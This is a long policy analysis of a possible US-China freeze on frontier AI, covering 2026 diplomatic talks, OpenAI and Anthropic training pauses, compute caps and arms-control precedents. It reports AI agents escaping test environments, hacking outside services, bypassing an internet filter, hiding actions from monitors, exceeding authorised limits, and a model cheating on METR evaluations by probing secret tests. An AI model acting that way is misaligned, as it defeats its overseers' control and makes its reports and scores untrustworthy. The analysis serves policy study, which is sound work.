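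The AI talks grew out of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during consultations on economic and trade issues the weekend before the summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel at those meetings. This link to trade puts AI on the agenda of officials who already meet often, but it also means that unrelated disputes over tariffs and minerals could disrupt the AI talks.

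Neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident or what a warning must contain. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security before the summit. The White House announced no such definition afterwards. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a more exact model. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches.

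The AI channel also depends on each side answering the other, and nothing made public about it obliges them to. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, more than six weeks after the summit.

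It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place in November. The White House had promised the "next exchange" by then, and The Korea Times took this to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said that meeting would advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials. One reason for caution is that American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 but no second round before Joe Biden left office.

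Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is a modest step, but it is the most useful item on the agenda for anyone who wants a freeze. Two governments that want to freeze a capability must first agree on how to tell whether a system has it, and comparing test methods is a way to start. Neither side has to give up anything, which probably explains why both could accept it.

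### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

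The second version permits far more, since an officer could approve an operation in the morning and leave software to pick every target for the rest of the day. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions stay with people.

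The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the talks also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which noted that Washington had not yet published its own. VOA found no written statement from the talks that mentioned the military agreement, so the public evidence for it is mainly Bessent's interview.

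Trump's description was even looser. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Biden and Xi had made a narrower, more specific statement in Lima in November 2024, which the White House put in writing. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

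Even if both leaders meant what Bessent reported, the understanding restricts how armed forces use AI and leaves companies free to build it. It may not change much in the armed forces either, because the Pentagon adopted a rule in 2012 that autonomous weapons must allow commanders appropriate human judgment over the use of force. A foreign government would also struggle to check compliance, because satellite photographs can't show whether an officer weighed a decision or merely clicked "approve".

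Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek report based on Associated Press reporting. Any result would add to the commitments described here.

### OpenAI's pauses

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then suspended research-cluster work in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it disclosed that early tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra, its next model. OpenAI describes a model at that level as able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given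 only a general goal.

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model as well as before its release. An internal group recommends the safeguards to the company's leaders, who accept or reject them under the oversight of a board committee, and no outsider has a vote. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved the team that assessed such risks, but OpenAI denied this.

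On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models meant for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold.

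OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the discovery of its agents' role in the attack to 20 July. If the company held back the large run from that day, the hold lasted at most 39 days, since the run might not have been ready to start in July.

Astra reached the Critical level despite the hold. OpenAI classed it as the company's first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's policy requires the company to add protections at this threshold and lets work continue once the company judges them sufficient. An interim agreement between governments would instead set a threshold that no party may cross while the deal lasts.

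A second pause followed within the month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it offline and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

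Those 11 days produced some safety results. OpenAI set teams of its own AI agents to attack the environments meant to contain them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. They escaped from isolated machines and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted training. The company, assessing its own systems, also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

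On 23 October, the public learned that OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A foreign government relying on the pause could have thought it was still in effect for three weeks after it ended.

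OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision protected customers, but OpenAI had already built the model, and withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent a company from using it in its own laboratories, where automated AI research would take place.

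### Anthropic's pauses and its weaker pledge

On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of simulated tasks and tools in which a model practises, so Anthropic suspended the higher-risk exercises without stopping all training.

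In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training stronger models whenever its safety measures fell behind their abilities. A new version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

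The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead and build the same dangerous systems. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, and that is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. OpenAI made a similar exception for itself in April 2025, when it wrote into its framework that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

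Both clauses are in effect an argument for a reciprocal deal. A company that refuses to stop because its rivals won't would lose that reason if a government stopped them all at once and a foreign government did the same. The companies might still not welcome a halt, since they also have investors and customers to satisfy.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal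 Control'* (2026).

The reported terms contain no limit on training or on any capability, and no Chinese company signed. A later agreement could still use the auditors, because if they gain real access to training records and learn to read them, the United States would have people who could confirm that its own companies were obeying a freeze. But if each company chooses its auditor and decides what the auditor may see, the accord will add little to what the companies already publish about themselves.

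### Whether any of this delayed a capability threshold

| Commitment | Binds | Holds back | End | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments, politically | Nothing | No date announced | None |
| Shenzhen understanding | Both leaders, on Bessent's account | Major military operations without a human; no AI development | No date announced | None |
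| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning and the largest planned run | Two weeks; 28 August for the large run | None known |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October, after repairs | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A public release | Unclear | None known |
| Anthropic, summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | After several weeks | None known |
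| Anthropic's revised policy | Anthropic | Development, but only with a significant lead | No fixed date | Mainly the company's own reports |
| White House Accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | Nothing | No date reported | An auditor for each company |

The two agreements between governments delayed nothing, and neither government claimed otherwise. Trump said at the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The company pauses slowed some work. If OpenAI's 39-day hold and 11-day pause each delayed its next models by their full length, the total delay was about seven weeks. The actual delay was probably shorter, because smaller-scale work continued and the company could plan during the stoppage. Seven weeks is just under a quarter of the seven-month lead over China that Finke estimates the United States has, so a stop of that length would not by itself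 have eliminated the lead.

OpenAI has only partly disclosed what the pauses cost. It said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The extra computing power is still needed after training resumes, and a competitor that monitors its models less closely avoids it.

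The pauses also show a practical problem for any freeze meant to let safety research continue. OpenAI's safety researchers use the same clusters and models as its other staff, so locking down the company's systems risked stopping some of their work too. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that in September the company needed its strongest models to find the holes in its own defences. A freeze that banned running frontier agents would have ruled out that test, but one with a broad exemption for safety work would give companies an excuse to keep running them.

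OpenAI meant to stop only for as long as its repairs took, and it ended both pauses when it was satisfied with them, so these cases don't show that a company acting alone can hold out for only a few weeks. Anthropic's rewritten policy is better evidence of how competition affects a company's willingness to stop, because it made that willingness depend on the company's lead. Together the cases suggest that a developer will stop by itself to fix a fault that could embarrass it or land it in court. No leading company has made the much larger sacrifice of halting for a year or more, which would be long enough for safety research or inspection methods to catch up.

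When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the August pause, he acknowledged the limits of acting alone and called for "shared safety standards" across the industry, according to ETV Bharat. The nuclear test halt of 1958 also rested only on announcements, but it was loosely reciprocal and lasted almost 34 months, which suggests that even loose reciprocity can add a lot to a pause.

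## Choosing the threshold and a measurable stand-in for it

The companies that paused in 2026 each decided what to stop and when to start again. Two governments that distrust each other need a limit that both interpret the same way. They could limit a capability, such as being able to do AI research alone, a proxy, such as the computing power used in training, or an activity, such as using a model for research inside the company that built it. A good limit tracks the danger, is easy for the other side to check and is hard to get around, but the limits that track the danger most closely tend to be the hardest to check.

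Negotiators also have to choose which capability to hold back. Help with novel biological weapons would probably be the easiest to agree on, because an epidemic could reach either country and few companies earn money from it. But freezing only that capability would leave most AI development untouched. Critical cyber ability is a poor candidate because OpenAI has already classed Astra at that level, so one side would have to give up something it has. Defenders also need the same skill to find security flaws in their own systems. Automated AI research could speed up progress in every other capability, and it may not have been reached yet. METR (2026) judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, would not enable fully automated AI research, though later models may be closer.

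### Why test scores make weak treaty language

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete in half its attempts, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. This was hard to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

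METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting attempts that involved cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. If a treaty had banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under either of the others.

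METR instead based its judgement about automated research on the long-term trend in AI and on test scores that OpenAI had shared. An expert can reasonably do that, but a rival government would then be relying on the company's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

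The software around a model can affect its score as much as the scoring method does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an AI system has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9 percent in a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize publishes both because the standard set-up compares models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A treaty would need to use the higher figure, because a country misusing a model would use the best tools it had.

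In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already publicised the effect of such settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. The company wanted a high score, so it had good reason to point out what was lowering it. Under a treaty, a high score could make the model illegal, so a company that knew of a setting that raised the score would have a reason not to disclose it.

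This weakens an otherwise sensible argument by the researcher Luca Righetti, which Scholefield and colleagues report. He argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. But a failure is reassuring only if the testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

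Righetti recommends first identifying the evidence that would persuade policymakers, then designing tests to produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a comparable measure for AI research. One sign of "Critical" self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Such a result would be hard to dispute, but governments would get it only after months of the automated research they meant to prevent.

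Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it. Even a perfect test would therefore show that a model is over the limit only after the model exists and its owner can copy it. To avoid this, some of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would make developers show that a system is safe before they build it. That could work for a national regulator, but under a treaty American and Chinese officials would have to accept safety evidence from each other's companies.

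### Training compute as a stand-in

Before a training run starts, an inspector can estimate its compute from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time. The estimate doesn't depend on how the model behaves or how anyone scores it.

Advocates of compute limits disagree widely on where to set the threshold. Among the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the lowest threshold for strict oversight is 10²¹ FLOP and the highest is 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. American reporting rules under Joe Biden started at 10²⁶, and Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have passed that figure. The thresholds vary both because the proposals have different aims and because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous system. Some researchers want to add other measures, such as a model's size or the quality of its training data, but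 there is no standard way to measure data quality, and size is harder to monitor than compute.

Negotiators would also have to decide which compute to count. A developer first trains a model on a large body of text (pre-training) and then refines it for particular kinds of work (post-training). Once trained, the model can also use more compute to answer each question. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5 to 62.7 percent without further training. A limit on training compute alone would not cover that gain, and a limit on pre-training alone would also leave out the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August.

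### Limits on an activity

A deal could instead limit large reinforcement-learning runs, which developers use to make models better at long tasks such as programming. This would probably target the danger more directly than a limit on total compute, because research is also a long task, but it would be harder to check. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could limit training by allowing a data centre only slow cables. Reinforcement learning is harder than other training to distinguish from running a finished model, because the model spends much of the run producing attempts at a task, as it would for a customer. A company could also save the successful attempts and train on them later, calling it ordinary fine-tuning.

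Internal use is closest to the danger, since automated research is itself a way of using a model. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is building a new AI system than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research. In 2025, they thought existing systems were too weak for this to matter much. Many AI companies already watch for customers who want help with biological weapons. Under a research freeze, however, each company would be watching its own staff, and the forbidden work would look much like permitted programming.

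| What the deal limits | Link to the danger | Ease of checking | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tested capability | Close in principle, but scores depend on the set-up | Poor; needs full access to the model | Weak test set-ups, undeclared models |
| Training compute | Loose, and looser each year | The best of these four | Better methods, more compute when the model runs |
| Large reinforcement-learning runs | Fairly close | Poor; resembles ordinary use | Calling the work something else |
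| Internal use for research | The closest | The worst; the company holds the records | A person who approves every step unread |

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, limits training compute and restricts research so that better methods don't undermine those limits. It bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

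These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Those models could stay in use, but nobody could train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous and because training methods may improve before the treaty takes effect. They describe their figures as guesses that need further study.

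The lower threshold fits with a rule that would let owners keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small group with unmonitored chips could not easily complete a banned run.

The research limits cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. A technical body sorts such research into "controlled" work, which continues under government monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research for a specific purpose, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal. The same body may grant exemptions from the training limits for activities it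 considers safe, including some safety evaluations and work on self-driving vehicles.

The technical body also keeps the limits up to date. It can require tests of newly trained models to see how capable a model a given amount of compute now produces. If waiting would create a security risk, its director can change a compute threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists only of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. This protects both countries from a rash decision, but it also lets a country that benefits from an outdated cap keep it in place.

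The draft agreement has no end date, and its final enforcement measures include military action. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt it in one step. They sketch a possible path with six stages, but don't recommend it. In the first two stages, the United States and China could build confidence in each other through promises, chip tracking and notices of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth. The world works on making superintelligence safe in the fifth and builds it under safeguards in the sixth.

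A partial interim agreement would fit at about the third stage. Without the research limits, a fixed cap on compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. The agreement's drafters might still be tempted to adopt only the compute limits, because governments can count chips more easily than they can police ideas, and Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

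### How a fixed cap erodes

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. Eighteen months after an agreement is signed, a training run at a fixed cap achieves what would have taken *r*^1.5 times as much compute on the day of signing. The table applies four published rates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly improvement | Erosion over 18 months | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run is then worth | Cap needed to hold ability steady |
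|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | About 5-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 6x | About 15-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²² |
| 16x | 64-fold | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²² |
| 60x | About 465-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²¹ |

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, a compute cap could remain useful through an 18-month deal, provided it started low, but at 60x a year, a legal run at the end of the deal would achieve more than a 10²⁶ FLOP run at the start. To prevent that, governments would have to lower the cap below the level at which MIRI's draft begins monitoring.

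The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 3x figure describes pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The 6x figure is the top of the 2x to 6x range that Bengio and colleagues give for yearly efficiency gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates close to 3x or 4x a year.

The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For several levels of ability, its author tracked how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level fell over time. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60x. The author expects about 20x over the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2x to 200x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar direct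 comparison and found rates from 2x to 400x, with a median near 10x, but calls the method "quite unreliable" because there is so little data.

"Catch-up" progress means reaching a level that another model has already reached, which is easier than going beyond it. A small model can learn from a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. For example, according to an article in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of a larger language model's abilities for about 3 percent of the training compute. During a freeze the strongest existing models would stay in use, so developers could keep learning from them with little compute. The high rates are therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly a trailing company or an outside country could catch up. They are a weaker guide to how quickly a company under the cap could surpass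 the best existing model, because it would have no stronger model to learn from.

Part of the measured progress may also depend on ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured, at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, from about 6-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to the Epoch AI article. If other improvements behave the same way, capping compute would also slow the progress that makes the cap less effective. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper projected the results up to 10²³.

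The same article gives its author's best guess as 10x a year, with an 80 percent range of 2x to 50x, and attributes much of the gain to better data. At 10x a year, a cap would weaken about 32-fold over 18 months, with a range of about 3-fold to 350-fold. A treaty shouldn't rely on any one of these rates, but even at the low ones the cap would need to be revised. Automated AI research would probably weaken the cap faster, which is a reason to limit such research as well as compute.

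### Limits on bomb yields and warships

Numerical limits have caused disputes even for things easier to measure than AI. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using formulas based largely on tests in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, transmits those waves better, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an equal American one unless the analysts corrected for the difference. They disagreed about the size of the correction, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit.

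The two governments had agreed to exchange geological data and calibration test results, but only once they ratified the treaty. The United States delayed ratification partly because it doubted that it could verify the limit, so the two sides did not exchange the data that might have settled the argument. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site with instruments close to the blast. A new protocol on measurement followed, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. Both countries had said since 1976 that they would respect the limit. They had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, since weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly.

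The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a limit can become a target. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap dozens of battleships and other large warships, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. For cruisers, which are smaller, the treaty set a maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit their number. The navies then competed to build cruisers up to both maximums, and Japan and Italy built some that were heavier than they declared. The treaty also had to define tonnage, and its definition excluded fuel and reserve water, which gave designers a reason to save weight on everything else.

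AI companies would probably respond to a compute cap the same way, by training many models just below it and shifting work into anything the definition left out. For example, a company might not count the compute a large model uses to write training data for a new one, or it might split a long run into several short ones. MIRI's draft addresses one such tactic by counting each operation either at a standard numerical precision or in the format the developer actually uses, whichever gives the higher total. Another lesson from the test ban is that the parties should compare measurements before they depend on them.

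### What the invented deal freezes

The terms below are the author's illustration and not a real proposal. The United States and China state that the purpose of their deal is to prevent AI systems from doing AI research and development without human direction. That sentence guides the interpretation of the deal but doesn't decide whether anyone has broken it. Four rules do the practical work:

- **New models.** No company may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a general-purpose model. The count includes pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute that other models use to produce its training data.
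- **Existing models.** No company may add more than 10²⁴ FLOP of further training to a model it already has, counted across all runs.
- **Automatic cuts.** Both caps fall to a third of their previous level every six months unless the two governments agree to stop the cut.
- **Research by AI agents.** Every experiment that trains a general-purpose model needs a written plan from a named researcher, who may sign at most five plans a week. A batch of small runs totalling less than 10²² FLOP counts as one experiment.

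The cap on new models is a hundred times as high as MIRI's, so at first it would affect only the largest developers. That makes it easier to accept but leaves much less margin for error, because nobody knows whether a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP could automate research. The cap on existing models is proportionally tighter than MIRI's because a modest amount of reinforcement learning on a strong model may be the quickest way to build an automated researcher.

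The automatic cuts correct a weakness in MIRI's updating procedure. If the two governments can't agree, the cap keeps falling, so neither can weaken the deal by stalling. Three cuts in 18 months would lower the main cap 27-fold, to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly matching progress of 9x a year. The cap would end up about five times stricter than necessary if the true rate were 3x, and about 17 times too loose if it were 60x. By the end, the cuts would also hurt businesses, because a company could not train a new model with much more compute than DeepSeek used for R1.

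Capability tests serve as an alarm. Before the freeze starts, each side trains the same small reference model, and the two compare their compute counts. They also agree on a set of research tasks. Each side then tests its new models in whichever set-up gives the highest score. If a model completes a research project alone, the governments must consult, even if its developer stayed under the cap. A low score doesn't permit anything that the other rules forbid.

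Safety researchers get no exemption from the caps, but they may run existing models as much as they like. OpenAI could still have used its own agents to search for holes in its defences, as it did in September. The limit of five plans a week is arbitrary, but it is meant to tie the amount of research to the number of human researchers, so that a company can't have one employee approve thousands of experiments designed by machines. It is the weakest of the four rules, because a researcher can sign a plan that an AI system wrote, and the company would hold the only record of who designed the experiment.

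## Whether both governments gain from a freeze, and for how long

The four rules of the hypothetical deal set out what the United States and China would freeze, but not whether either government would gain from agreeing or how long both would want to keep the deal. Two general arguments about rivals support a short deal with little inspection. A recent economic model gives a rough idea of how short, if its assumptions hold.

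### Two obstacles to any deal between rivals

Political scientists have often explained cooperation between rivals by how much each cares about the future. A state keeps its promise today because it would lose the benefits of later cooperation if it cheated, so a long relationship should help. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agrees that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, but argues that it can also make the deal harder to reach.

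He divides cooperation into two stages. In the first, each state holds out for its preferred version of the agreement, losing something for every month without one, until one of them gives way. In the second, they live under the agreement, and either can gain for a while by cheating before the other notices. The longer they expect the terms to bind them, the more the better version is worth and the longer each will hold out for it. In the simplest form of the model, the average wait for an agreement is

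*D* / (*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)),

where *D* is the difference in value between the two versions, *r* is the yearly rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each loses per year without a deal. In Fearon's example, *D* is 1, each state loses 5 a year and the discount rate is 10 percent. The average wait is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63 percent of the time. If they cared more about the future and discounted it at 5 percent, the formula would give an average wait of two years.

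The same reasoning applies when the benefits of cooperation will last only for a fixed period. The shorter the period, the sooner the states settle on average. Fearon's example is central banks that agree to support a currency. He doesn't recommend short arms agreements, but the reasoning applies to them too. A government that would never accept a permanent cap on training compute might accept a one-year cap, because a poor bargain does less harm if it ends soon. In 1972 the United States accepted lower launcher ceilings than the Soviet Union's in an agreement due to expire after five years.

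This advantage has limits. If both governments expect to renew the deal, they have a reason to fight over the first version, because it will be the starting point for the next. A known end date can also tempt each side to cheat just before it. Fearon gives this temptation little weight because it weakens when states are unsure when cooperation will end, but a treaty with a stated expiry date removes that uncertainty. His model also allows only two versions of the deal. He concedes that when states can split the difference, bargaining theory does not clearly predict whether patience delays agreement.

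A state that thinks it has the advantage can hold out against a freeze, as the early Cold War illustrates. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Donald Trump took a similar position in September 2026, when, according to CBS News, he said that China wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

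Fearon also expects states to discuss monitoring, sign something vague or not bargain at all when they doubt they can enforce a deal. The AI dialogue and the "minimum guardrails" of 2026 fit that expectation.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that enforcement is difficult because inspectors also learn things unrelated to compliance. The monitoring side needs enough access to be confident that the other is complying, but the other side can't safely allow so much that its rival learns how to attack or outbuild it. If the least access that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely give, no deal is possible. Without this security risk, fear of secret cheating should not be enough to prevent a deal, because a state that means to comply could prove it by letting inspectors go anywhere.

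In the 1990s, the security office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed visits to his palaces and to that office, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen. The naval treaties avoided this problem because spies could count battleships in a shipyard.

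Inspections can also be designed to check compliance without revealing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. For the treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987, American negotiators designed a sensor for a missile factory's exit that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

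Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in very large contests, but it did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) that much of today's discussion of arms control is still about how adversaries can prove compliance without exposing themselves to espionage.

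AI has most of the features that make the trade-off severe. The activity that a freeze would limit closely resembles permitted work and takes place next to other secrets. One data centre may hold a company's model files, serve a defence ministry and run research that a rival could copy. An inspector would learn fairly little of this by counting chips, but would have to read an experiment to tell whether a person or an AI system designed it. In September, Trump said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up".

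### Four payoffs and two conditions

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the enforcement problem in his November 2026 preprint. He imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which is close to the threshold in the hypothetical deal. Each can then comply or secretly advance.

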